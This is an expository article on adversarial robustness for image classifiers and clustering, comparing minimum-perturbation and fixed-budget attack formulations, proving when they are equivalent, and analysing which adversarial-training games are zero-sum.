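# Smallest perturbation or largest error: two ways to formulate adversarial robustness

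## The two attack problems and the terms needed to compare them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, the input is an image and the model is a classifier, which scores each class it knows (cat, dog, ship and so on) and outputs the class with the highest score. An attacker might add a pattern to the pixels of a cat photograph, often too faint for a person to notice, that changes the output from cat to dog. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer under such changes.

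An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x with correct label y, so the model receives x + δ. A loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is, with higher values meaning a worse answer. The attacker wants a small δ and a high loss, but these goals conflict because a higher loss usually takes a larger perturbation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares attack algorithms, treats both goals as objectives of a single problem. Most attackers simplify this problem by optimising either the size of δ or the loss and limiting the other, which gives two families of attack.

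A minimum-perturbation attack fixes how much damage counts as success and searches for the smallest change that does it. With ‖δ‖ for the size of the perturbation, θ for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and τ for the loss threshold, the problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to L(θ, x + δ, y) ≥ τ

A fixed-budget attack does as much damage as possible with a change no larger than the perturbation budget ε:

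maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In both cases x + δ must still be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. The two problems have several names. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020) calls them perturbation minimization and loss maximization, while *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) calls them "min-radius form" and "max-loss form". Many papers call the minimum-perturbation attack a minimum-norm attack. Either attack can also be targeted, meaning that it succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer.

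### How large is a perturbation?

A norm is a rule that turns a list of pixel changes into a single size. Four are common, and they can give different sizes for the same changes, even in an image with two pixels. Suppose both pixels start at 0.5. One attacker raises the first by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.4. Another raises the first by 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged.

| Norm | What it measures | δ = (0.3, −0.4) | δ = (0.5, 0) |
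|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any pixel | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The two perturbations are equally large under ℓ2, but the spread-out one is smaller under ℓ∞ and the concentrated one is smaller under ℓ0 and ℓ1. (Strictly, ℓ0 is a count and not a norm, but it is usually grouped with the norms.) "The smallest perturbation" therefore has no meaning until a norm is chosen, and the choice is partly arbitrary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presents attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but declines to say which norm is best, because none of them matches human perception perfectly.

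The disagreement grows with the size of the image. Araujo and colleagues compared the perturbations allowed by an ℓ2 budget with those allowed by an ℓ∞ budget, choosing budgets that gave the two sets equal volume. They proved that the overlap between the sets shrinks towards zero as the number of pixels grows, so a defence against one kind of perturbation need not help against the other. Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, show a milder effect. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 43% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and 37% under ℓ2 attack. The corresponding figures for a network trained against ℓ2 attacks were 37% and 52%.

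### How wrong is the model?

The simplest loss is the 0-1 error, which is 1 when the model gets the input wrong and 0 when it gets it right. People care about this error, but it is nearly useless for finding an attack. Most attack algorithms follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the loss fastest, and the 0-1 error is flat almost everywhere, so it gives them no direction to follow. Researchers therefore optimise a smoother loss.

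The logit-margin loss is the highest raw score, or logit, of any wrong class minus the logit of the right class. If the cat photograph scores 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, the loss is −2. If a perturbation changes those scores to 1.5, 2 and 0, the loss is 0.5 and the model predicts dog. The loss is zero at the decision boundary, where the right class ties with the highest-scoring wrong class. A minimum-perturbation attack with this loss and τ = 0 ends at the boundary, while a higher τ requires the wrong class to lead by a larger margin.

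Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and then takes minus the logarithm of the right class's probability. In the cat example it rises from about 0.17 to about 1.05. It is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error count, and a correct answer can have a higher loss than a wrong one. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. With 1,000 classes, a model can spread its probability so thinly that the right class wins with barely more than one in a thousand. The answer is correct, but the cross-entropy is about 6.9. If instead two classes share nearly all the probability and the right one narrowly loses, the answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only about 0.7. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will choose the first case over the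 second, even though the model's answer is still correct.

Suppose the logit-margin loss for the two-pixel image is 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ − 1, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to the two pixels. With no perturbation, the loss is −1 and the model classifies the image correctly. Under ℓ2, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is (0.12, 0.16), which has size 0.2. An attacker with a fixed budget of 0.1 can therefore raise the loss only to −0.5 and fails, while an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise it to 0.5 and succeeds. The choice of norm affects the direction of the smallest perturbation as well as its size. Under ℓ1, it changes only the second pixel, by 0.25, while under ℓ∞ it changes both pixels by about 0.14.

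The usual measure for a whole test set is robust accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines it using each image's margin, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify the image. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose margin is larger than ε. Plotting it against ε gives the robustness curve, which starts at ordinary accuracy and falls as ε increases.

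For large networks, these figures are estimates. An attack searches for successful perturbations, and any it finds is at least as large as the true margin, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Benchmarks also tend to report only one point on the curve. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, runs a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack at a single budget.

### The defender, and the games the two sides can play

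So far the attacker has taken θ as given. The defender chooses it. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average loss on the data low. Adversarial training, in its standard form, looks for the θ that makes the average loss low after the attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in square brackets is the fixed-budget attack. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, alters them to attack the current model, adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images, and repeats this many thousands of times. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it.

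The formula above is a minimax problem, in which one player minimises the worst that the other can do. It also describes a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses, because the attacker maximises the same quantity that the defender minimises. *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, expresses this as two objectives that add up to 0.

In a non-zero-sum game, the players' objectives are not exact opposites, so one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. For example, a spammer wants the message to reach people and sell something, while the filter's operator wants legitimate mail to arrive. In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. Adversarial training has this order because the attacker picks δ after θ is fixed. The order of moves doesn't determine whether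 the objectives are opposed, so a game can be both leader-follower and zero-sum.

### From spam filters to minimax training

In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace research on adversarial robustness to work on spam filtering in 2004. They call the 2014 start date often given in deep learning papers a misconception.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game. The filter's side gains from correct answers, loses from mistakes and incurs a cost for each message feature it measures. The spammer gains when spam gets through and incurs a cost for each feature changed. Against a known filter, the spammer's best move is the "minimum cost camouflage", the lowest-cost set of changes that makes the filter pass the message. This is a minimum-perturbation attack that measures changes in money or effort instead of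 by a norm. Unlike in the two formulas above, the spammer leaves the message alone if the camouflage would cost more than getting through is worth.

Dalvi and colleagues also considered Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. They proved that one exists in a simple case, where each alteration of a message either costs one unit or is impossible, but they thought computing one was hopeless in general. They instead studied single moves, in which the filter first ignores the spammer, the spammer then makes its best reply, and the filter makes its best reply to that.

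Their spammer knew the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought unrealistic. Lowd and Meek's spammer can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The goal is to find, among the messages that pass, the one closest to the email with the best sales pitch. They measured distance with a weighted ℓ1 norm, so that deleting the product's name can count for more than deleting some other word. For linear filters with continuous features, they showed that the spammer can get as close to the smallest possible distance as desired with a manageable number of test messages. The spammer needs to change only one feature, the one with the most influence per unit of distance, as also happened with the two-pixel image under ℓ1.

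Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, brought the minimum-perturbation problem to deep networks, asking for the smallest ℓ2 change that makes a network give an image a chosen wrong label. As Carlini and Wagner describe the method, the constraint was hard to handle directly, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the change's squared size and the loss for the chosen label, then searched over the weighting for the closest image that received that label. People could not tell some of the altered ImageNet photographs from the originals. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), training on such images was not yet practical, because each one required a slow optimisation. *DeepFool* (2015) also searched for the smallest change, but accepted any change of label.

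The fixed-budget attack has a separate origin in computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) concluded that an attacker does better to seek the most confident mistake within some maximum distance of the original than to just cross the decision boundary. Crossing it is strictly enough, but a defender can undo a bare crossing by shifting the threshold slightly. Biggio, Corona and colleagues increased the maximum distance to simulate attackers with more freedom. Their attacker minimises a score for maliciousness, which is equivalent to maximising the model's loss. They tested the attack on malware in PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it.

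In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017, conference version 2018), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues put the fixed-budget attack inside training, which gives the minimax formula above. They traced its form to the statistician Abraham Wald. PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, so they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that gradient methods will not find much higher losses, but they acknowledged that it cannot rule out an isolated higher maximum. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, kept more than 89%. In 2023, Robey and colleagues called the zero-sum formulation of adversarial training ubiquitous and argued that it was a mistake.

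### What the definitions leave open

Both problems involve the same image, the same model and the same two quantities. How much the choice between them matters depends on how much the answer to one reveals about the other. Knowing the smallest successful perturbation for every threshold may or may not be enough to determine the largest loss for every budget.

Even if the information is the same, the games may differ. In the standard formula, the attacker's payoff is the loss. If the attacker instead minimises ‖δ‖, the payoff becomes a distance, and which perturbations count as successful now depends on the defender's choice of θ. It is not obvious that this game is still zero-sum, or what the defender should optimise.

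A spammer, or someone hiding malware in a PDF, may want the smallest change that works, or may be happy to make any change small enough to escape notice, even the largest. People often recommend the minimum-perturbation problem for attackers who want the change to be small, but it matches only the first of these goals.

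## What changes mathematically when objective and constraint are swapped

For a single input and a fixed model, swapping the objective and the constraint changes very little. The largest loss at every budget determines the smallest perturbation at every loss threshold, and vice versa. The proof is short and doesn't require a linear model, but it assumes attacks that find the exact optimum.

### Why each answer determines the other

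Fix the input x, its label y and the model's parameters θ, and write L(δ) for the loss after the perturbation δ. Then define two functions:

V(ε) = the largest L(δ) over all allowed δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

R(τ) = the smallest ‖δ‖ over all allowed δ with L(δ) ≥ τ

A perfect fixed-budget attack achieves V(ε), and a perfect minimum-perturbation attack achieves R(τ). With the logit-margin loss, R(0) is the input's margin. If no perturbation reaches τ, R(τ) is infinite. The two functions are related as follows:

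R(τ) ≤ ε exactly when V(ε) ≥ τ

To prove this, suppose first that R(τ) ≤ ε. Then some perturbation of size at most ε causes a loss of at least τ. The fixed-budget attacker can choose it, so V(ε) ≥ τ. Now suppose that V(ε) ≥ τ. The perturbation that achieves V(ε) has size at most ε and causes a loss of at least τ. The minimum-perturbation attacker can choose it, so R(τ) ≤ ε. Both inequalities therefore mean that some perturbation of size at most ε causes a loss of at least τ.

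The proof assumes that a largest loss and a smallest perturbation exist. For images, a continuous loss guarantees both whenever the threshold is reachable, because every pixel stays between 0 and 1. A tie between the right class and a wrong one must also count as a success. If the wrong class had to be strictly ahead, successful perturbations could keep shrinking toward one that only produces a tie, so there would be no smallest successful perturbation.

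*A perturbation view of level-set methods for convex optimization* (Estrin and Friedlander, 2020) proves the same relation for a general pair of swapped problems and shows what happens when an optimum doesn't exist. In one example, the true optimum is 0, but solving the swapped problem gives −1. This happens because a sequence of ever-larger matrices gets arbitrarily close to satisfying the constraint without ever satisfying it. Pixel values are bounded, so image attacks avoid this particular failure.

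V and R need to satisfy a further condition to be inverse functions, so that V(R(τ)) = τ. *Variational properties of value functions* (Aravkin, Burke and Friedlander, 2012) proves that two swapped problems have inverse values and identical solutions if solutions exist and every solution meets its constraint with equality. The theorem doesn't require convexity. Estrin and Friedlander give an example where the condition fails, minimising |x| subject to |x| ≤ 1, because the solution x = 0 doesn't reach the limit of 1. The same happens to an attacker when the model already gets an image wrong. The image's margin is 0, but its loss at a budget of 0 is already above the threshold.

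Let R(τ) be the size of the smallest perturbation that raises the loss to at least τ, and let V(ε) be the largest loss the attacker can cause with a perturbation of size at most ε. Under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, V(R(τ)) = τ for any threshold that the attacker can reach and the original image doesn't already exceed. If a perturbation of size R(τ) overshot τ, the attacker could shrink it slightly and still reach τ, so R(τ) would not be the smallest size. This argument fails for ℓ0, because shrinking a change doesn't reduce the number of changed pixels. R(V(ε)) can be smaller than ε when V levels off before ε, because a smaller perturbation then causes the same loss.

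Pairs like this are much older than machine learning. The isoperimetric problem, which Estrin and Friedlander date to the second century BCE, is to find the curve of fixed length that encloses the largest area. The swapped problem is to find the shortest curve that encloses a given area, and a circle solves both. Similarly, in Harry Markowitz's theory of investment, an investor can minimise risk for a required return or maximise return for a tolerated risk.

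### A linear example

Suppose a model computes the score 3a + 4b − 5 for an input with two features, a and b, and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. Unlike pixel values, these features can take any value. The input (2, 1) belongs to the positive class and has a score of 5. Let the loss be minus the score, so the loss is −5 at this input and 0 at the decision boundary.

Under ℓ2, the attacker does best to move directly against the weights (3, 4), which have length 5. Each unit of movement in that direction raises the loss by 5, so for thresholds of −5 or more:

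V(ε) = 5ε − 5 and R(τ) = 1 + τ/5

The margin is R(0) = 1. The inverse relation holds at τ = 2.5, since the smallest perturbation that reaches this loss has size R(2.5) = 1.5, and the largest loss within a budget of 1.5 is V(1.5) = 2.5. Both attackers choose the same perturbation, (−0.9, −1.2).

With τ = 0, the minimum-perturbation attacker makes the same move whatever the budget is. The fixed-budget attacker's move grows with the budget.

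| Budget | Fixed-budget attacker | Minimum-perturbation attacker, τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | moves by (−0.3, −0.4), reaches loss −2.5 and fails | needs (−0.6, −0.8), which has size 1 and exceeds the budget |
| ε = 2 | moves by (−1.2, −1.6), reaches loss 5 and succeeds | moves by (−0.6, −0.8), reaches loss 0 and succeeds |

The attackers agree about whether the model withstands each budget, as the proof requires. But when the budget is 2, the fixed-budget attacker moves the input twice as far as the minimum-perturbation attacker and causes a much more confident mistake. The minimum-perturbation attacker would make the same move if the threshold were 5.

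Under ℓ∞, the attacker can change both features by the full budget, so each unit of budget raises the loss by 3 + 4 = 7. That gives V(ε) = 7ε − 5, R(τ) = (5 + τ)/7 and a margin of 5/7. Under ℓ1, the attacker puts the whole budget into b, which has the larger weight, so the margin is 5/4. *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (Chan, 2020) derives the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ solutions for linear models with any number of features.

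In all these cases, the margin is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights, which measures how much the score can change per unit of perturbation. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, extend this rule to other models by approximating them as linear near the input. They first look for a perturbation that stays within the budget and changes the class. In the approximation, no such perturbation exists if the budget times the dual norm of the gradient is less than the correct class's lead over the others. They therefore keep one requirement as a constraint and optimise the other, which gives the two attack problems again. The fixed-budget attack may leave the class unchanged, and the minimum-perturbation attack may make a change that people can see.

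### From one input to the robustness curve

The previous section defined robust accuracy by each image's margin, and the relation with τ = 0 justifies this. A perfect attacker with budget ε makes the model err on an image exactly when that image's R(0) is at most ε. The error at that budget is therefore the share of images with R(0) ≤ ε, so one number per image, R(0), is enough to draw the whole robustness curve.

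Suppose five images have margins of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The model gets the first one wrong without any perturbation, so accuracy starts at 80%. Robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.3, 20% at 0.5 and zero at 0.9.

This gives minimum-perturbation attacks a practical advantage. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that a researcher can run such an attack once, sort the distances and read off accuracy at every budget. A fixed-budget attack gives accuracy at only one budget per run. A researcher can instead use it in a binary search for the smallest budget at which it succeeds on each image, which amounts to computing R(0) from V. With a perfect attack the search is reliable, because V never falls as the budget grows.

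The usual summary figures can also be computed from the curve. The median margin, 0.4 in the five-image example, is the budget at which error reaches 50%. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) finds the median distance this way. The area under the curve is the average margin, here 0.38, because an image with margin r contributes its share of accuracy at every budget from 0 up to r. Scionis and colleagues use the area to compare attacks on the same model, because a stronger attack finds smaller perturbations and leaves less area under its curve.

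Margins don't measure how bad the mistakes are, though. To find the largest loss at a given budget, and not just whether the model makes a mistake, you also need R(τ) for other thresholds.

### The penalty form

An attacker can also avoid constraints altogether and put both goals into one objective:

minimise ‖δ‖ − λL(δ) over δ

The weight λ sets how much extra size the attacker will accept for one more unit of loss. *Lecture33 attack overview* (Chan, 2020) introduces this penalty form and the other two problems as "three equivalent forms of attack". The equivalence is weaker for the penalty form than between V and R, because for some budgets no value of λ gives the right perturbation.

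Suppose the attacker first fixes a perturbation budget ε. The largest loss it can achieve is then V(ε), so it only has to choose the ε that minimises ε − λV(ε). On a graph of V against ε, this is the point where a line of slope 1/λ, lowered from above, first touches the curve. If each extra unit of budget adds less loss than the one before, V bends downwards, and every point on the curve can be reached with some λ. Where V bends upwards, the line touches the curve only at points on either side, and no λ reaches the points between them.

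*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example in which this happens everywhere: minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2. To turn this into an attack, let u = sin x be the size of the perturbation and let the loss be 0.8 − cos x, which equals 0.8 − √(1 − u²). The loss is −0.2 for the original input, crosses the boundary at u = 0.6 and reaches 0.8 at u = 1. The margin is therefore 0.6, but no value of λ gives this solution in the penalty form. The best choice is u = 0 when λ is below 1 and u = 1 when λ is above 1, and the two tie at λ = 1. The attacker therefore either leaves the input unchanged or makes a perturbation of size 1, when 0.6 would be enough.

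Ramirez and colleagues show that the right weight exists for convex problems under standard conditions. In an attack, "convex" means that the loss bends downwards, or is straight, as the perturbation changes. Even then, the plain penalty form can still behave badly. In the linear example, each unit of movement adds 1 to the size and 5 to the loss, so an attacker stays still if λ is below 0.2 and moves forever if it is above 0.2. Chan shows that the perturbation can also grow without limit for ℓ1.

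One of two common repairs is to penalise half the squared ℓ2 size instead of the size itself. The solution for the linear model is then a step of λ times the model's weights, which here has size 5λ. Setting λ to 0.2 reaches the boundary, and setting it to 0.3 gives the perturbation of size 1.5 found earlier.

The other repair is to stop rewarding the attacker for loss beyond the threshold:

minimise ‖δ‖ + λ max(τ − L(δ), 0) over δ

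This version penalises only the shortfall. Chan describes the attack by Carlini and Wagner as having this form. With τ = 0, any λ above 0.2 now gives exactly the smallest successful perturbation in the linear example, and any λ above 3 does so in the curved one. In general, λ must exceed the most that the attacker could reduce the perturbation's size, per unit of loss, by stopping short of the threshold. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalties on constraint violations from their criticism for a similar reason.

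The constrained and penalty forms are not equivalent in general, although they are commonly said to be. *Generating Band-Limited Adversarial Surfaces Using Neural Networks* (2021), in its account of Carlini and Wagner's method, calls them equivalent because some positive weight makes their solutions match. Such a weight can exist when the penalty stops at the threshold, but not every weighted sum has one. Szegedy and colleagues were more careful in 2013, writing that their penalty method would be exact for convex losses but was only an approximation for neural networks.

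Even when a suitable weight exists, the attacker usually has to find it by trial and error. Unlike a budget, which limits the perturbation's size directly, a weight doesn't correspond to any particular size or loss until someone solves the problem.

### Where the equivalence stops

The relation between V and R holds for each input separately but not for averages over inputs, because the average largest loss and the average margin can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose two models are evaluated on the same two images. For model A, V(ε) = ε − 1 on both images. For model B, V(ε) = ε − 3 on one image and 10ε − 2 on the other.

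| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Margins of the two images | 1 and 1 | 3 and 0.2 |
| Average margin | 1 | 1.6 |
| Average largest loss at ε = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Average largest loss at ε = 2 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 2 | 0% | 50% |

A defender choosing between these models would pick B to maximise the average margin but A to minimise the average loss at either budget. The image with the small margin dominates the average loss because its loss rises steeply, while the image with the large margin dominates the average margin. Doubling all of a model's scores doubles its logit-margin loss but leaves every margin unchanged.

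In this example, the model with the higher robust accuracy changes as the budget grows, and the same happens with real models. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports that a budget of 0.3 favours the network of Mądry and colleagues, while a budget of 0.35 would have favoured Binary ABS. Scionis and colleagues found that moving away from RobustBench's usual budget changed the rank of nearly every defence they compared. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 defences moved by at least five places. For this reason, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) recommends comparing whole robustness curves, as *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) had proposed.

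The relation also assumes that each attacker solves its problem exactly, which is rarely possible for neural networks. Liang and colleagues note that mixed-integer programming can find exact smallest perturbations only for small cases with certain kinds of network and distance. Practical algorithms can stop at a suboptimal perturbation, so a fixed-budget attack may fail with a budget of 0.5 on an image where a minimum-perturbation attack succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.4. The reverse can also happen, so experiments are needed to determine which kind of algorithm does better.

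A perturbation found by an attack on either problem still gives a bound for both. If it has size 0.4 and loss 0.1, it proves that V(0.4) is at least 0.1 and that R(0.1) is at most 0.4. A failed search proves nothing about either function, so showing that a model is safe requires proving an upper bound on V or a lower bound on R. Methods for doing so exist for both problems, and a bound proved for one implies a bound for the other. For example, if R(0) is greater than 0.3, then V(0.3) is below zero.

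Both attackers also have to use the same loss. In practice, a fixed-budget attack often maximises cross-entropy, while a minimum-perturbation attack looks for a change of class. With two classes this difference is harmless, because cross-entropy increases with the logit-margin loss and always equals log 2 (about 0.69) at the decision boundary.

With more classes, the difference matters because a correct answer can have higher cross-entropy than a wrong one, as in the earlier example with 1,000 classes. Even an attack that perfectly maximizes cross-entropy within a fixed budget can then fail on an image whose margin is within that budget.

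Finally, some thresholds can't be reached. The two-pixel image from the previous section had the loss 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ − 1, and both pixels started at 0.5. Neither can rise by more than 0.5, so the loss can't exceed 2.5. The minimum-perturbation problem with a threshold of 3 is therefore infeasible, whereas the fixed-budget problem always has a solution, though the loss it achieves may be low. Setting R(3) to infinity keeps the relation between V and R true, but an attacker running a search algorithm can't know in advance whether to keep searching. If the threshold is unreachable for even one image in a dataset, the average of R is also infinite, although the median may still be finite.

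### Both problems in convex clustering

In *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, Zheng and Li (2025) state both attack problems for clustering, which sorts data into groups without using labels. They use convex clustering, which gives every data point a centre and balances keeping each centre near its point against pulling the centres towards each other. A parameter γ sets the strength of the pull, and points that end up with the same centre form a cluster. Zheng and Li chose this method partly because it has exactly one solution for any dataset.

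The attacker alters the data before the algorithm clusters it. This makes the attack a bilevel problem, because evaluating each perturbation requires solving another optimisation problem to find the new clusters. One of Zheng and Li's models maximises the change in the clusters while keeping the perturbation within a budget. The other minimises the perturbation while requiring the change to reach a chosen level. Zheng and Li expect the minimum-perturbation model to be harder to solve, because there is no explicit description of which perturbations change the clusters enough.

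The proof about V and R also applies here, with the change in the clusters as the loss, provided the optima exist. They are less certain to exist than for images, because clusters change in jumps, so the loss is not continuous.

Zheng and Li's stability results start from calmness, which means that a solution moves by at most a constant times the size of the perturbation. The centres can move without any point changing cluster. The clusters are guaranteed to stay the same if the averages of the groups stay distinct, the links within each group are strong enough, and γ lies between two bounds computed from the altered data. For example, the points 0, 2, 10 and 14 form the clusters {0, 2} and {10, 14}. Zheng and Li calculate that the point at 10 can move down by up to 1.2 or up by up to about 12.7 without changing the clusters, provided that γ lies between the bounds for the altered data. Moving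 it down by 14 puts it in the cluster with 0 and 2.

Such a guarantee is a lower bound on R. Zheng and Li also conclude that any perturbation that changes the clusters must either weaken the links too much or leave no gap between the two bounds on γ. They overlook a third possibility, that a gap remains but γ falls outside it.

To measure the change, they count the ordered pairs of points that were in the same cluster and are now apart, or the reverse. If s of n points move from one of two clusters to the other, the count is 2s(n − s), which rises until about half the points have moved and then falls. With five points, moving either two or three gives 12. Zheng and Li regard this as a defect because they want a measure that never falls as the perturbation grows. The relation between V and R doesn't depend on that property, because V(ε) is the largest value anywhere within the budget and so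 can't fall as the budget grows.

They also conclude that 1 minus the Rand index, a standard measure of agreement between clusterings, does have the property. But this quantity is the same pair count divided by n(n − 1), so it must rise and fall with the count.

In their main experiment, Zheng and Li took one measurement from each of 100 flowers in the Iris dataset and shifted five of the values by the same amount. Shifts between −1.15 and 4.30 changed nothing. At 4.30, six flowers changed cluster and the count jumped to 1,128. With a budget of 7, the largest count was 4,974, at a shift of −6.45. The smallest shift that reached a count of 1,200 was −5.65. So V(7) = 4,974 and R(1,200) = 5.65, which fits the relation.

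Zheng and Li then compared a search over a fine grid of shifts with fmincon, a general-purpose optimiser in MATLAB, on the fixed-budget problem. The optimiser took 2 to 5 seconds and the grid search took 13 to 16, but the optimiser found a smaller change on all three datasets. On Iris it returned a shift of −7.97, which is outside the budget of 7, so that comparison may have used a larger budget. On Seeds, a dataset of measurements of wheat grains, the optimiser reached a count of 4,752 with a shift of 1.985, nearly the whole budget of 2. The grid search reached 5,750 with a shift of 0.95.

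## Which versions of the contest are zero-sum

Each attack problem becomes a game only once the defender also has a goal. A defender facing a minimum-perturbation attacker might want a low loss, a large margin or few errors, and the two sides' payoffs sum to zero for only some of these goals.

Abolfazli, Sharifi and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization*, describe adversarial training in a form that leaves both goals open. The defender minimises a training loss on the perturbed inputs, and the attacker minimises a separate attack objective. Setting the attack objective to minus the training loss gives the standard minimax formula. Other choices give other games, including two with a minimum-perturbation attacker:

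| Attacker | Defender | Zero-sum? | Does the defender's θ change the attacker's options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximises the loss within a budget | minimises the same loss | yes | no |
| minimises ‖δ‖ while the loss reaches τ | minimises the loss | no | yes |
| minimises ‖δ‖ while the loss reaches τ | maximises that smallest ‖δ‖ | yes | yes |

### A fixed-budget attacker and a defender with the same loss

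This is the zero-sum game of standard adversarial training. The limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε doesn't depend on θ, so the defender can make perturbations less effective but can't change which ones the attacker is allowed to use.

The game is zero-sum only if the attacker and defender use the same loss. If the attacker maximises cross-entropy while the defender minimises the number of errors, the game is not zero-sum, even with a fixed perturbation budget. Robey and colleagues base their non-zero-sum game on that mismatch between losses, not on a switch to finding the smallest perturbation.

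In a zero-sum game, perturbations that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender, so it doesn't matter which one the attacker picks. In other games it can matter a lot. Abolfazli and colleagues use the "optimistic" convention, under which the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. This is mathematically convenient but an odd assumption about an attacker.

### Why a loss-minimising defender gains nothing from robustness

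Suppose the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that raises the loss to at least τ, and the defender minimises the loss after the attack. The previous section showed for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ that when the loss is continuous, the smallest perturbation never raises it above τ. If it did, a slightly smaller perturbation would also succeed. The attack therefore raises the loss of any input that starts below τ to exactly τ, whatever the model.

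An input that starts at or above τ needs no perturbation, so it keeps its original loss. As long as the attacker can reach the threshold, this gives:

loss after the attack = max(L(θ, x, y), τ)

The right-hand side depends only on how the model handles the unperturbed input. With the logit-margin loss and τ = 0, every model that classifies all the training images correctly gets the best possible average, 0, whether its margins are 0.001 or 10. The defender is therefore doing ordinary training, with a loss that doesn't improve any further once an answer is correct.

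This also shows why the game isn't zero-sum. If a change to the model cuts an input's margin from 1 to 0.5, the attacker's payoff rises from −1 to −0.5, but the defender's payoff doesn't change.

Using cross-entropy for the defender doesn't help much. With two classes, the attacked loss at the boundary is still the same for every model. With ten, it ranges from about 0.69 to about 2.30, depending on how the model spreads probability over the classes that aren't tied for first place. The defender would then be optimising that spread rather than the distance to the boundary.

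Training on such perturbations can still make the model more robust. A trainer normally holds δ fixed while updating θ, and lowering the loss at a point on the boundary pushes the boundary away from it. In the linear example from the previous section, where each unit of movement raises the loss by 5, lowering the loss by 1 everywhere increases the margin from 1 to 1.2. The attacker then moves the input to the new boundary, and the attacked loss returns to 0, so the value of the defender's stated objective hasn't changed even though the model is more robust.

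One natural repair is to let the attacker give up when success would require too large a change, like the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 model. If the attacker abandons any input whose margin exceeds ε, the model's error rate is the same as against a perfect fixed-budget attacker, so a defender who counts errors ranks models the same way in both games. The other repair is to include distance in the defender's payoff.

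### A defender who maximises the margin

The simplest way to do that is to make the attacker's cost the defender's gain:

max over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ min ‖δ‖ subject to L(θ, x + δ, y) ≥ τ ]

The attacker's payoff is −‖δ‖ and the defender's is ‖δ‖, so this game is zero-sum. A game with a minimum-perturbation attacker can therefore be zero-sum, as long as both payoffs are defined by distance rather than loss. With τ = 0, the part in square brackets is the input's margin, which some training methods try to increase directly.

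Being zero-sum doesn't make average margin the right thing to maximise, however. Consider a new pair of models, each evaluated on the same two inputs:

| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins of the two inputs | 0.1 and 3 | 1 and 1 | |
| Average margin | 1.55 | 1 | A |
| Smallest margin | 0.1 | 1 | B |
| Error at a budget of 0.5 | 50% | 0% | B |
| Error at a budget of 2 | 50% | 100% | A |
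| Error against an attacker with no limit | 100% | 100% | tie |
| Average logit-margin loss after a smallest-perturbation attack, τ = 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |

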